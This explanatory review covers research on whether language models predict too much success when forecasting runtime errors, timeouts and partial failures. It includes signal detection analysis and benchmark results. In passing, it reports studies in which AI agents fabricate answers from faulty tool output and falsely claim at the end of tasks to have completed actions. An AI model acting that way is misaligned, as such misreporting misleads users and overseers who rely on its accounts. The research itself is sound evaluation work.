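# Happy-path bias: how language models predict runtime errors, timeouts and partial completion

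## What it means to predict a failure, and how a bias toward success is measured

Happy-path bias is a language model's tendency to predict success more often than the available evidence and the failure rate of similar runs justify. The happy path is the course a program or task takes when every step works as intended: the file exists, the server answers, the loop ends. Software testers use the term for the case that doesn't exercise a program's error handling. If a model planning to run a script or change a database leans toward expecting success, it has little reason to make a backup or check that a folder exists.

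It is hard to establish whether models are biased toward predicting success, because most commands succeed and a forecaster who always predicts success is usually right. Showing a bias requires counting both the failures a model predicted as successes and the successes it predicted as failures, along with a rough estimate of how many of each mistake a good forecaster would make.

### Before the run and after it

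An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a terminal. In each round of its loop, the agent proposes a command and predicts what it will do, the tool runs the command, and the agent reads the output and chooses the next step. The prediction is usually implicit. For example, an agent that plans to copy a file and then edit the copy assumes that the copying will work.

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes prediction a separate step. The agent drafts an action, and a language world model (a language model that predicts how an environment responds to an action) writes a forecast of the result. The agent receives this forecast only if the world model assigned its own words a high enough average probability, and may then revise the action. If the agent revises it, the world model writes a forecast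 for the new action. The system then executes the action, compares the forecast with the real result and turns any mismatch into a written rule for later forecasts. Because the forecast is written before the action runs, a researcher can score it.

An agent can also go wrong later, when it reads the result. Suppose it predicts that a package will install, but the installation fails. If the error message is clear, the agent will usually correct its forecast. But if it misreads the result as a success, it won't correct the forecast.

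Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied misreading by injecting faults into the tools of four agents. Of 2,100 runs set up with a fault, 17.3% ended in a fabricated answer, a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact. The type of fault explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs where the fault was a truncated but plausible result, and in 11.1% where it was a command that reported failure through its exit code. In one run, a truncated read returned half of the rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without a retry or a warning. The experiment did not test forecasting, since the agents never had to state what they expected.

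In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs and asked the same models to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. These estimates were for whole tasks rather than single commands. When reviewing finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of the repairs worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the attempt averaged 99%, against a true success rate of 22%. In all three models, estimates made before the attempt distinguished repairs that worked from those that failed slightly better than estimates made afterwards, although with 100 tasks the differences could be chance.

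### Four ways for a run to go wrong

An exception is an error signal that stops a running program unless the program handles it. In Python, `int("seven")` raises a `ValueError` because the text is not a number. If the program catches the exception and substitutes a default value, it keeps running and, from the outside, the run looks like any other success.

An exit code is the number a command returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success. `mkdir reports` returns 0 if it creates the folder and 1 if a folder of that name already exists. The absence of that folder is a precondition, something that must be true for an action to work. A nonzero code doesn't always mean failure, though. The search tool `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be what the user wanted.

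A timeout occurs when a time limit passes and the system stops either the command or its wait for the command to finish. `sleep 60` times out under a 30-second limit but succeeds under a 90-second one, so a prediction of a timeout is partly a prediction about the limit. If only the wait stops, the command may still be running in the background after the agent has moved on.

Partial completion occurs when a run makes some of its changes and then fails. For example, `cp a.txt b.txt backup/` copies the first file even if the second does not exist, then returns a non-zero code, so the folder receives only one of the two files. This leaves an intermediate state, which is the condition of files, data or services after some but not all steps have taken effect. Longer tasks can leave much messier intermediate states.

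These outcomes overlap. An uncaught exception makes the Python interpreter return exit code 1, and a timeout can interrupt a run halfway through its changes. Researchers therefore have to decide which signals count as failures before they measure failure rates. Otherwise, two studies of the same commands could report different rates.

### One tendency, several names

Researchers have no settled term for the bias toward success, and some use the same word for different things. Kaddour and colleagues use the term "overconfidence". *MiraBench* (2026), a test of video models that predict the results of a robot's actions, uses "optimism bias". In one of its cases, the real robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a video of a successful lift. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure optimism as the share of failing robot actions that a model scores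 as successes.

Other work examines what models believe after a run. *From Language to Action* (2026) had language models control a simulated robot and compared the success they believed they had achieved with what the simulator recorded. It found that the models "significantly overestimate their performance". Claude was the one exception, but it did not fail in any trial, so it had no failures it could mistake for successes.

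"False success" has two meanings. In forecasting, it is a prediction that a run will succeed when it fails. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses it for an agent's claim, at the end of a task, to have done something that the system's records show did not happen. Such claims made up 45% of failures in simulated airline customer service and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. These rates don't measure what the agents would have predicted before starting.

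### Two kinds of error

Suppose a model predicts the outcome of each of 1,000 commands before it runs, and 100 of them will fail. The model flags 40 of those 100 as failures, along with 9 of the 900 that will succeed.

| | Run fails (100) | Run succeeds (900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicts failure** | Caught failure: 40 | False error: 9 |
| **Model predicts success** | False success: 60 | Correctly predicted success: 891 |

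A false error is a prediction of failure for a run that succeeds. The model correctly predicts 40 failures and 891 successes, an accuracy of 93.1%, but it misses 60% of the failures. A rule that always predicts success has an accuracy of 90.0%, only 3.1 points lower.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. It supposes that each command produces some amount of evidence of failure, and that failing commands produce more of it on average. The evidence from failing commands and the evidence from succeeding ones form two bell curves of equal width, which overlap. The model flags a command when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Locke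 and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the standard estimates. With H the share of failing runs flagged as failures, F the share of succeeding runs so flagged, and z the inverse of the normal distribution function,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In the example, H is 0.40 and F is 0.01, so z(H) is about −0.25 and z(F) is about −2.33. This makes d′ about 2.07 and c about 1.29. A d′ of zero would mean that the model predicted failure equally often for commands that failed and commands that succeeded. A positive c means that the model needs stronger evidence to predict a failure than an unbiased model would.

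The split matters because two models with the same accuracy can make opposite errors. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied these formulas to the related question of whether a model recognises when it should act. On a test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Advice that would improve one model would therefore make the other worse.

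For the same reason, a low rate of false successes proves little by itself. On one group of simulated robot tasks, a model that Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned scored only 2.5% of failing action sequences as successes, but it also scored 99.4% of successful sequences as failures. Its AUROC, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, was 0.493, where guessing gives 0.5. The model predicted failure for almost every sequence, as it had before fine-tuning, when the two rates were 2.5% and 99.7%.

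The estimates have weak points of their own:

- The wording of the question can move the criterion. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reversed form, so that "No" meant "act". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act turned out to be a preference for the word "No". A model with that habit would look optimistic if asked "Will this command fail?" and pessimistic if asked "Will it succeed?" Even the mention of exceptions in a prompt changes how often models predict them, as Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, found.
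- The two curves may differ in width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which measured how well models tell their own correct answers from incorrect ones, reports unequal widths in every model it tested. A d′ computed from a single pair of H and F then depends somewhat on where the threshold happened to lie, and should pass for an approximation.

### Base rates and costs

A positive criterion is not yet a bias. If failures are rare, a good forecaster should want strong evidence before predicting one. The relevant quantity is the base rate p, the share of all runs of a given kind that fail. The other consideration is what each mistake costs. The best criterion is

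c\* = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false error / cost of a false success) ] / d′

When the costs are equal, the cost ratio drops out and the formula reduces to the one that *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives for maximising the share of correct answers. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, an experiment on monkeys, gives the version with costs, but with the payoff for each combination of signal and response in place of the cost of an error. Locke and Robinson give the example of a doctor who might lean toward a positive diagnosis in an unclear case, because missing a cancer can be deadly while a false alarm causes stress and expense.

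For the 1,000 commands, p is 0.1, and if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best criterion is ln(9)/2.07, about 1.06. The model's criterion is 1.29, so it leans slightly toward success. If a false success does 20 times as much harm as a false error, as it might when the command deploys software to a live service, the best criterion is ln(9/20)/2.07, about −0.39, far below the model's. The table shows the consequences at the same sensitivity, counting each false error as one unit of harm and each false success as 20.

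| Threshold | Failures caught (of 100) | False errors (of 900) | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 2,000 |
| The model as it stands, c = 1.29 | 40 | 9 | 93.1% | 1,209 |
| Best for equal costs, c = 1.06 | 49 | 16 | 93.3% | 1,036 |
| Best for the 20-to-1 cost, c = −0.39 | 92 | 232 | 76.0% | 392 |
| Always predict failure | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 900 |

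Correcting the model's bias toward success to maximize accuracy makes it right on only two more commands per thousand. Setting the threshold to minimize the harm from wrong predictions lowers accuracy by 17 points but cuts that harm by two thirds. By this measure, even always predicting failure does better than the uncorrected model. A bias toward success can therefore have little effect on accuracy but do a lot of harm, which a benchmark that reports only accuracy won't show.

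A model can also predict fewer failures than occur without being biased. The most accurate threshold flags 65 commands, although 100 fail, because many failing commands look just like succeeding ones, and commands with that appearance are more likely to succeed. The measure of bias is the distance between c and c\* when false successes and false alarms are equally bad. How cautious to be in a particular deployment is a separate decision, which a model can leave to its user by stating a probability of failure. If the two errors are equally bad, the user should treat a command as a likely failure above 50%, but if a false success is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off drops to 1 in 21, or about 5%.

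Published results seldom include both error rates, but *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) does. It tested how well 20 models predict the response of software environments to an action, using 1,632 items, of which 155 (9.5%) ended in an error or a blocked action. The models predicted success in 6.58% of their decisions on the error items and predicted an error in 1.21% of their decisions on the normal items. The false-success rate is about five times the false-error rate, but this does not by itself show a bias toward success, because an unbiased forecaster would also have a higher error rate on the rarer outcome. Normal items outnumber error items almost ten to one, so the models made more than 300 false predictions of error and only about 200 false predictions of success. Some responses were refusals or showed neither prediction, which prevents a clean estimate of d′ and c.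 The error items also cover a narrow range of failures, since 89 of the 155 use the same construction, in which the action names something that does not exist.

### An early version of the task

Researchers were training models to predict runtime errors before agents with terminals became common. In *Static Prediction of Runtime Errors by Learning to Execute Programs*, Bieber, Goel and colleagues (2022) treated the problem as classification. Given the text of a program that can't be run yet, a model must name the error it will produce or answer "no error". Their data came from Project CodeNet, a collection of solutions submitted to competitive programming problems. They ran each Python submission once, on a sample input, and recorded the result, classing any program still running after one second as a timeout. After they removed long programs and those that call functions they define, 2.44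 million programs remained, with 26 outcome classes including "no error".

Error-free programs made up 93.4% of the total, so a model that always answered "no error" would have scored 93.4%. The researchers therefore reduced the share of error-free programs in the test set to about half. They also drew training batches in which programs with and without errors were, on average, equally common.

Balancing errors and non-errors was a sensible way to find out whether a model can recognise errors at all, but it removed the conditions under which happy-path bias would show. The best criterion for separating errors from non-errors is ln(0.934/0.066)/d′, or about 2.65/d′, at the original mixture, and zero at half and half. A model trained on the balanced batches learns the zero criterion. On the original stream of programs it would probably predict far too many false errors, and the balanced scores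 don't measure how many. The labels, by contrast, undercount errors, since one sample input exposes only some of the errors a program can produce, and a few programs marked "no error" would have failed on different data.

Three standard types of neural network predicted the right class for 62.8% to 66.1% of programs in the balanced test. Bieber and colleagues did better with a network modelled on a Python interpreter. It steps through the program line by line, and at each line sends part of the probability onward and part to an "error" endpoint. The best version, which also received a written description of the input, reached 73.8%. It also identified the failing line in 68.8% of the programs that had errors, although its training labels contained no line numbers.

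The description of the input helped every type of network because it can supply information that the code lacks. For example, one program tries to read several lines of input where the problem supplies only one, so it stops with an `EOFError`, Python's signal that the input has run out. The code doesn't show how many lines the input will hold. The interpreter-like network predicted "no error" with 71% confidence without the description and an `EOFError` with 99% confidence with it.

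## Predicting exceptions in short programs

Bieber and colleagues trained networks only to predict errors. General language models have had no such training, and how often they predict an exception depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In experiments that list failure among the possible answers, models predict errors in some programs that run successfully and miss errors in some that fail. Other experiments ask only for a program's output and record how often the model predicts an exception instead. In those, models mostly predict success.

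### Tests that offer failure as an answer

*THROWBENCH* (Prenner and Robbes, 2025) contains 2,466 programs that people submitted to programming contests, written in Python, Java, C# and Ruby. Most contain a bug that raises an exception on a given input. The median program is 18 lines long, and the set covers 37 types of exception. One Python program turns its input into a list and, if the input passes a few checks, calls `islower` on the list, which raises an `AttributeError` because lists have no such method. One Java program divides its first number by its second and receives −1 and 0. The prompt gave the model the code, the input and a list of the exceptions possible in that language, and the model could also answer that no exception would occur.

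Six open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reached F1 scores between 19% and 38%. F1 combines precision, P, and recall, R. Here precision is the share of a model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of programs for which it gave the right answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Qwen2.5-Coder did best, with 40.8% precision and 35.9% recall. The models recognised divisions by zero fairly well but did badly on overflows and on null references, where a program uses an object that isn't there. No model scored above 17% on Java's `NullPointerException`.

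An F1 score doesn't show whether a model makes more false successes or false errors. If a program raises an `IndexError`, the answers "`KeyError`" and "no exception" lower the score equally, though only "no exception" is a false success. Prenner and Robbes also give a separate F1 score for programs that run correctly, which ranged from 9.0% to 30.5% across models and languages, but models with opposite biases can get the same score. Of the 834 Python programs, 75 run without an exception. A model that answers "no exception" for 675 programs, including all 75, would have an F1 of 20% on that class, with 600 false successes and no false errors. A model that gives that answer for only 15 programs, and is right about 9 of them, would also have an F1 of 20%, with 6 false successes and 66 false errors.

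The programs also differ from ordinary code in that most of them fail. Only 221 of the 2,466, about 9%, run correctly, so a model has few chances to predict an error that doesn't occur.

A score that covers only failures cannot show whether a model favors one answer. Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, examined three systems that help to write tests for Java code by deciding whether a test should expect an exception. One of them, TOGLL, answered "exception" for all 2,722 developer-written tests that needed that answer, but a system that always answered "exception" would also score 100% on those tests. Deleting the documentation that lists the exceptions a method can throw lowered accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points. But replacing three or four influential tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) frequently reversed a correct answer from TOGLL.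 These tokens were often just line breaks, so some of TOGLL's success came from the layout of the tests.

An older result seems to show a model that predicts too many errors. *CODEFLOW* (Le, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Python programs, some of which crash. It reported a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.99 for GPT-4o, and its discussion treats a crash as the positive class. On that reading, GPT-4o caught nearly every crash, but 29% of the crashes it predicted did not happen.

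The reported figures are inconsistent, however. With a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.89, Claude would catch 89 of every 100 crashes, miss 11 and raise about two false alarms. That is about 13 mistakes in at least 102 programs, so its accuracy should be at least 87%, but the same table gives 77.98%. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 70%, slightly above the reported 69.24%. The precision and recall may come from a different measurement in the paper, where the positive class is a line of code that runs. In that case, GPT-4o predicted that too many lines would run, which would suggest that it missed crashes. Because it is unclear what the figures measure, the result is not evidence of a bias toward predicting either crashes or successful runs.

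### Planted errors and unfamiliar rules

Testing a model on matched programs with and without an error can measure both how often it misses errors and how often it predicts errors in valid programs. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, took 491 valid programs in a small C-like language and made five invalid copies of each. Every copy contains one planted error: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a modulo by zero, or an undeclared variable. The prompt gave the language's grammar and formal rules. The model had to answer "success" or "error" and, for an error, name the rule the program broke.

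Marinov and colleagues tested whether models apply the rules they are given or rely on patterns learned in training. They ran each program under six configurations, combining two notations for the rules with three sets of symbols. The first set used the ordinary symbols, the second swapped familiar meanings, so that `+` meant subtraction, and the third replaced operators and keywords with unfamiliar signs.

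The paper highlights false successes, in which a model judges an invalid program to be valid. On programs that a language model had translated from C++, the reasoning model DeepSeek-Qwen 32B made 822 mistakes, of which 695 (85%) were false successes. This is little evidence of a bias toward predicting success, because five sixths of the programs are invalid. A model that erred equally often on valid and invalid programs would make 83% of its mistakes on the invalid ones.

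Dividing each count by the number of programs where that mistake was possible makes the comparison fairer. The ranges in the table cover the three strongest models.

| Source of the programs | Median length | False successes, of invalid programs | False errors, of valid programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 19 lines | 509–779 of 4,860 (10–16%) | No count given |
| Translated by a language model | 106 lines | 695 of 4,950 (14%), DeepSeek-Qwen 32B only | At most 127 of 990 (13%), DeepSeek-Qwen 32B only |
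| Generated by a fuzzer | 786 lines | 372–1,484 of 4,920 (8–30%) | 341–453 of 984 (35–46%) |

On long programs produced by a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs or inputs for testing, false errors are more frequent than false successes. Even the lowest false-error rate, 35%, is above the highest false-success rate, 30%. On the short programs written by people, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B showed the opposite pattern. It made 549 false successes, a rate of 11%, and at most 49 false errors among 972 valid cases, or 5%. The limit of 49 follows from its average accuracy of 88.7%, which corresponds to 661 mistakes, at least 63 of which named the wrong rule for an invalid program.

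Five sixths of the fuzzer's programs were invalid, which complicates the result for them. Setting aside some malformed answers, the criterion calculated from the rates is between about −0.1 and −0.7, where a positive value would mean reluctance to predict failure. A forecaster who knew the proportion of invalid programs would set the criterion lower, at about −0.9 or below. The models did not have that information, so it would be unfair to call them optimistic for not using it.

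Most of the mistakes on short programs also come from the altered symbols. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B was right on 98% to 99% of the human-written programs with ordinary symbols, but on 71% to 77% when the symbols' meanings were exchanged. If `*` stands for division, then `3045 * 0` is a division by zero, but a model that reads `*` as multiplication will predict success. Such a mistake shows that the model used the symbol's usual meaning, but it is weak evidence about how the model would predict failures in a familiar language.

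### Finding a bug that some input can trigger

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) avoided the unequal mix by choosing 500 C programs, exactly half of which violate the property being tested. The programs are up to 400 lines long and come from a competition for software-verification tools. The researchers asked 14 models whether the property holds, for example that the program never misuses memory or that its arithmetic never overflows, and the prompt offered both answers.

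All 14 models confirmed correct programs more reliably than they detected faulty ones. Each recognised over 84% of the programs where the property holds, but four found fewer than half of the violations. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognising 98.3% of the correct programs and 92.0% of the violations. The much smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.7% and 49.4%. If both kinds of program are equally common and both kinds of error equally bad, the best signal-detection criterion is zero. Opus's criterion is about 0.36 and Qwen3-8B's about 0.67, so both models predicted "no violation" more often than the evidence available to them justified.

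The bias toward predicting no error was stronger in longer programs. Qwen3-32B detected 90.0% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines, and Opus fell to 77.7% in the longer group. Accuracy on correct programs stayed about the same for most models. With the fuzzer's programs, by contrast, models predicted more false errors as length increased.

Part of the difference is probably that checking a property means searching all possible inputs for one that breaks it, while someone forecasting a single run usually knows the input. A model that finds no bad input will naturally answer that the property holds, and longer programs make the search harder. Bayer and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,069 missed violations, and it attributed 44% of them to the tested model overlooking the situation that triggers the bug.

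In another 27% of cases, the model's output identified the bug but included an argument that it was harmless. These cases are harder to explain as a failed search. Predicting success despite evidence of failure is much closer to happy-path bias than overlooking a rare input is.

### A prompt that never mentions exceptions

In all of these tests, the prompt included the information that the program might fail. Spiess and colleagues began by leaving this out. They used CRUXEval, a benchmark of very short Python functions. The model receives a function and an input and completes a statement of the form `assert f(input) == ??`. The standard prompt includes two worked examples, and the function returns an ordinary value in both.

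To obtain failures, Spiess and colleagues automatically altered the inputs, with changes suited to each data type, and ran the functions on the altered inputs. For example, a function that returns the fourth item of a list works on a list of five items but raises an `IndexError` on a list of three. After discarding duplicates, they put inputs that produced a value in one set, with ten new inputs for each of 684 functions, and inputs that raised an exception in another, with 834 cases. The exception set includes 36 infinite loops, which the researchers stopped after five seconds.

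The predictions were scored in two ways. A strict match requires the model's response to contain the type or message of the exception that occurred, or a phrase that clearly describes it. An any match requires only a sign that the model expected some exception. A strict match allows descriptions because models sometimes describe a failure without naming it, for example by saying that the code will crash because its arguments must have the same length.

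Spiess and colleagues tested how well the three models that had done best on ordinary inputs predicted exceptions. GPT-5.2 had a strict match in 14.8% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 48.6% and GPT-5 Nano in 72.0%. The any-match scores were barely higher, at 14.8%, 50.7% and 73.2%, so the models seldom confused one exception with another. When they were wrong, they usually mentioned no exception, as GPT-5.2 did in 85% of the failing runs.

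The same models were much better at predicting ordinary values. On the original and altered inputs that ran normally, Gemini 3 Pro was right 99.3% of the time, GPT-5 Nano 96.6% and GPT-5.2 81.4%. Any false error would count as a wrong answer here, so Gemini's false-error rate was at most 0.7%, compared with a false-success rate of about 49%.

Whether that gap amounts to a bias again depends on how common failures are. Pooling the two sets gives a failure rate of about 10%, for which the most accurate criterion is at most 0.88. Gemini's criterion is at least 1.23, so it predicted success more readily than that failure rate justified. The figures for the two GPT models are too imprecise to show whether they were biased, because some of their wrong answers on normal inputs could have been predictions of errors that didn't occur.

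The results also vary with the type of exception. The table gives strict matches under the original prompt for the five most common types.

| Exception | Cases | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `TypeError` (wrong type of data) | 358 | 56.0% | 5.3% | 27.7% |
| `ValueError` (right type, unusable value) | 152 | 81.6% | 15.1% | 75.7% |
| `IndexError` (position outside a list) | 138 | 95.5% | 24.6% | 61.6% |
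| `AttributeError` (no such method or property) | 73 | 94.4% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| `KeyError` (no such entry in a dictionary) | 54 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 98.2% |

`TypeError` makes up 43% of the cases and lowers every model's average. Spiess and colleagues point out that Python raises it for many unrelated mistakes, from passing the wrong number of arguments to looping over something that isn't a collection.

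The scoring may have inflated GPT-5.2's 83.3% on `KeyError`. Python's message for a `KeyError` is the missing key. A strict match accepts the message alone, and a response that repeats the function's input will often contain the key by accident. Without the `KeyError` cases, GPT-5.2's overall score drops from 14.8% to 10%.

### One instruction and one example

Spiess and colleagues then added an instruction to give the exception's type and message if the code raises one, along with a worked example that ends in an `IndexError`. A separate version included an instruction to analyse the type and value of every variable but did not mention exceptions. A fourth version combined the two additions. The table shows the strict matches.

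| Prompt | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 14.8% | 48.6% |
| With types | 73.5% | 15.6% | 81.9% |
| With exceptions | 88.5% | 80.6% | 98.2% |
| With both | 89.9% | 81.3% | 98.9% |

Mentioning exceptions in the prompt raised GPT-5.2's score more than fivefold on the same programs and inputs, so the model could evidently work out most of these failures. Its low score under the original prompt therefore came more from a tendency not to report exceptions than from an inability to recognise them (in signal detection terms, more from its criterion than its sensitivity).

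A prompt that makes a model predict more failures could also make it predict failures that don't happen. To measure this effect, Spiess and colleagues gave the models the combined prompt on inputs that run normally. GPT-5 Nano's accuracy rose slightly, from 96.6% to 96.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.3%. GPT-5.2's fell from 81.4% to 76.0%. It now predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly. The causes of the remaining losses are unclear.

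The prompt raises GPT-5.2's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on runs that fail and lowers it by 5.4 points on runs that succeed. It therefore improves overall accuracy only when more than about 7.5% of runs fail. If a missed failure does more harm than a false alarm, the prompt is worth using at lower failure rates too.

The loss may also overstate the effect of asking about exceptions. On CRUXEval's original inputs alone, GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.1% to 76.2% under the combined prompt. It fell by similar amounts when the researchers kept the original prompt but changed the inputs or code, to 79.6% on altered inputs, 76.4% on rewritten but equivalent code and 75.8% with renamed variables. A model that had memorised answers to a public benchmark would show this pattern, although Spiess and colleagues suggest only that GPT-5.2 may generalise less well than GPT-5 Nano. If memorisation is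 the reason, about two of the 5.4 points come from the model no longer recalling those answers.

The comparison between models also needs some caution, because Spiess and colleagues ran all three at their default settings, which can differ in how much a model reasons before it answers. That could be why a small model beat a larger and newer one from the same company.

### Whether the prompt rules out the right answer

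The original prompt allows no correct answer for a function that crashes. It asks for a literal, which is a plain value such as `17` or `"abc"`, tells the model to answer even if the function is incorrect, and forbids extra information. A model that gives a plausible value may have predicted the crash and simply followed its instructions. Spiess and colleagues raise this possibility and describe the behaviour as a form of sycophancy, in which a model follows instructions too literally.

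Their own results show that obedience to the instructions can't be the full explanation. GPT-5 Nano received the same instructions and still reported the right exception in 72% of cases. GPT-5.2 reported it in a quarter of the `IndexError` cases but in only one of the 73 `AttributeError` cases, and obedience should have suppressed both equally. The prompt about types raised Gemini 3 Pro from 48.6% to 81.9%, even though it still required a literal and never mentioned exceptions. Gemini had apparently missed many exceptions because it hadn't checked the types carefully, and once it did, the required format didn't stop it from reporting them.

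The objection remains strong for GPT-5.2. The instruction about types barely helped, while permission to report exceptions helped a lot. The added text both reminded the model that code can fail and gave it an acceptable way to say so. The revised prompt, as printed in the paper, also drops the instruction to answer even if the function is incorrect and replaces an ordinary-value example with an `IndexError` example. The experiment can't separate these effects.

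The original prompt is more realistic than the improved one in not mentioning exceptions. A developer who asks what a function returns doesn't usually add that it might raise an exception, and an agent planning its next command gets no such reminder. But the original prompt also demands a bare value, which is less realistic because an agent writing a plan can note that a step may fail. The 14.8% figure therefore probably understates how often GPT-5.2 would foresee an exception in practice. A better test would leave exceptions out of the question and let the model answer in its own words, which none of the four prompts did.

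### Newer models and longer scripts

Evidence on exceptions from models released later in 2026 is sparse. Recent work on ordinary output prediction shows that execution length still affects accuracy. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families on Python and C++ programs without letting them run code. The best model predicted 93.0% of final outputs correctly on inputs that led to shorter executions and 77.0% on inputs that led to longer ones. The inputs differed in other ways too, so length may not account for the whole gap.

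The most recent figures on exceptions come from a much harder task. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict what happens when machine-learning scripts run. AI agents wrote the scripts, which are typically about 200 lines long. The prompt named exceptions and timeouts as possible outcomes, listed the installed packages and described the data. The researchers also told the models to predict an exception if a file or column was missing. Of the 1,700 test scripts, 525 ran cleanly.

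Qwen3-Coder-Next, which answered without reasoning first, correctly labelled only 43.2% of the clean runs. It labelled every script, so it must have predicted a failure for the other 56.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which reasoned at length, correctly labelled 59.6% of the clean runs. It left some scripts unlabelled, but it still predicted a failure for at least 20% of the clean runs, and possibly for as many as 40%.

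These rates are far from those of a model with a fixed expectation of success. The two models also did poorly on crashes, naming the correct exception in 20.2% and 58.8% of cases. Like an F1 score, however, these scores count a wrong exception and a prediction of success as the same mistake, so they don't show how many misses were false predictions of success.

A forecaster who knew that 69% of the scripts failed would also predict failure often, and would accept many false predictions of errors as a result. But the prompt didn't give the failure rate. The models may have inferred from the quality of the code that failure was likely, or the instructions about exceptions may have made them too ready to predict one. Ko and colleagues did not run the same scripts without mentioning failure in the prompt, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

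## Predicting infinite loops and timeouts

A program that raises an exception usually stops and leaves an error message. A program in an endless loop does neither, and from the outside it looks like a slow program that is about to finish. Predicting a timeout involves three questions: whether the program ever stops, whether it stops within a given limit on a given machine, and what it has done by the time the caller gives up waiting. Most research concerns whether programs ever stop. The best models now predict this well on test programs, with no clear bias toward predicting success. There is much less evidence about time limits.

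### Why no method works for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) presents the standard argument, which starts by assuming that such a checker exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

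The proof doesn't prevent anyone from getting the right answer for a particular program. A loop that counts from 1 to 10 obviously stops. Bayer and colleagues used a C program that repeatedly subtracts 2 from a number until it reaches 0. The variable can't hold a negative number, so subtracting 2 from 1 wraps it around to its largest possible value, 4,294,967,295. An even number eventually reaches 0, but an odd number never does, because it stays odd even after wrapping, so the loop runs forever. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrapping but still predicted that the number would reach 0.

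### How well models recognise endless loops

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested five models on C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, the competition that also supplied Bayer and colleagues' programs. Of the 2,328 programs tested, 65.6% stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. The models could classify each program as terminating, non-terminating or unknown.

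The competition's scoring treats a missed endless loop as the worst mistake, because it could freeze software in use:

- A correct "terminates" earns 2 points.
- A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if the model also gives a valid proof, and 0 otherwise.
- "Unknown" earns 0.
- A wrong "does not terminate" loses 16 points.
- A wrong "terminates" loses 32 points.

If p is the probability that the program terminates, answering "terminates" earns 2p − 32(1 − p) points on average. This is better than answering "unknown" only when p is above 94%.

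Sultan and colleagues also tested a voting method. They sampled ten answers from a model for each program, ignored any "unknown" answers and accepted a verdict only if all the others agreed. If they disagreed, the result was "unknown". The F1 scores in the table are for single answers.

| Model | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating | Score, single answer | Score, voting | "Unknown" with voting |
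|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

PROTON, the competition's best verification tool, scored 3,685 out of a maximum of 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third.

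Voting helps because answering "unknown" forgoes at most 2 points, while a wrong verdict loses 16 or 32. It raised GPT-4o's score most, by 5,691 points, and Qwen3's by 2,670, because these models didn't repeat many of their mistakes in all ten answers. Voting can't remove a mistake repeated in all ten, and it also discards correct verdicts. Qwen3's F1 on non-terminating programs fell from 0.78 to 0.59 because F1 counts every "unknown" as an error.

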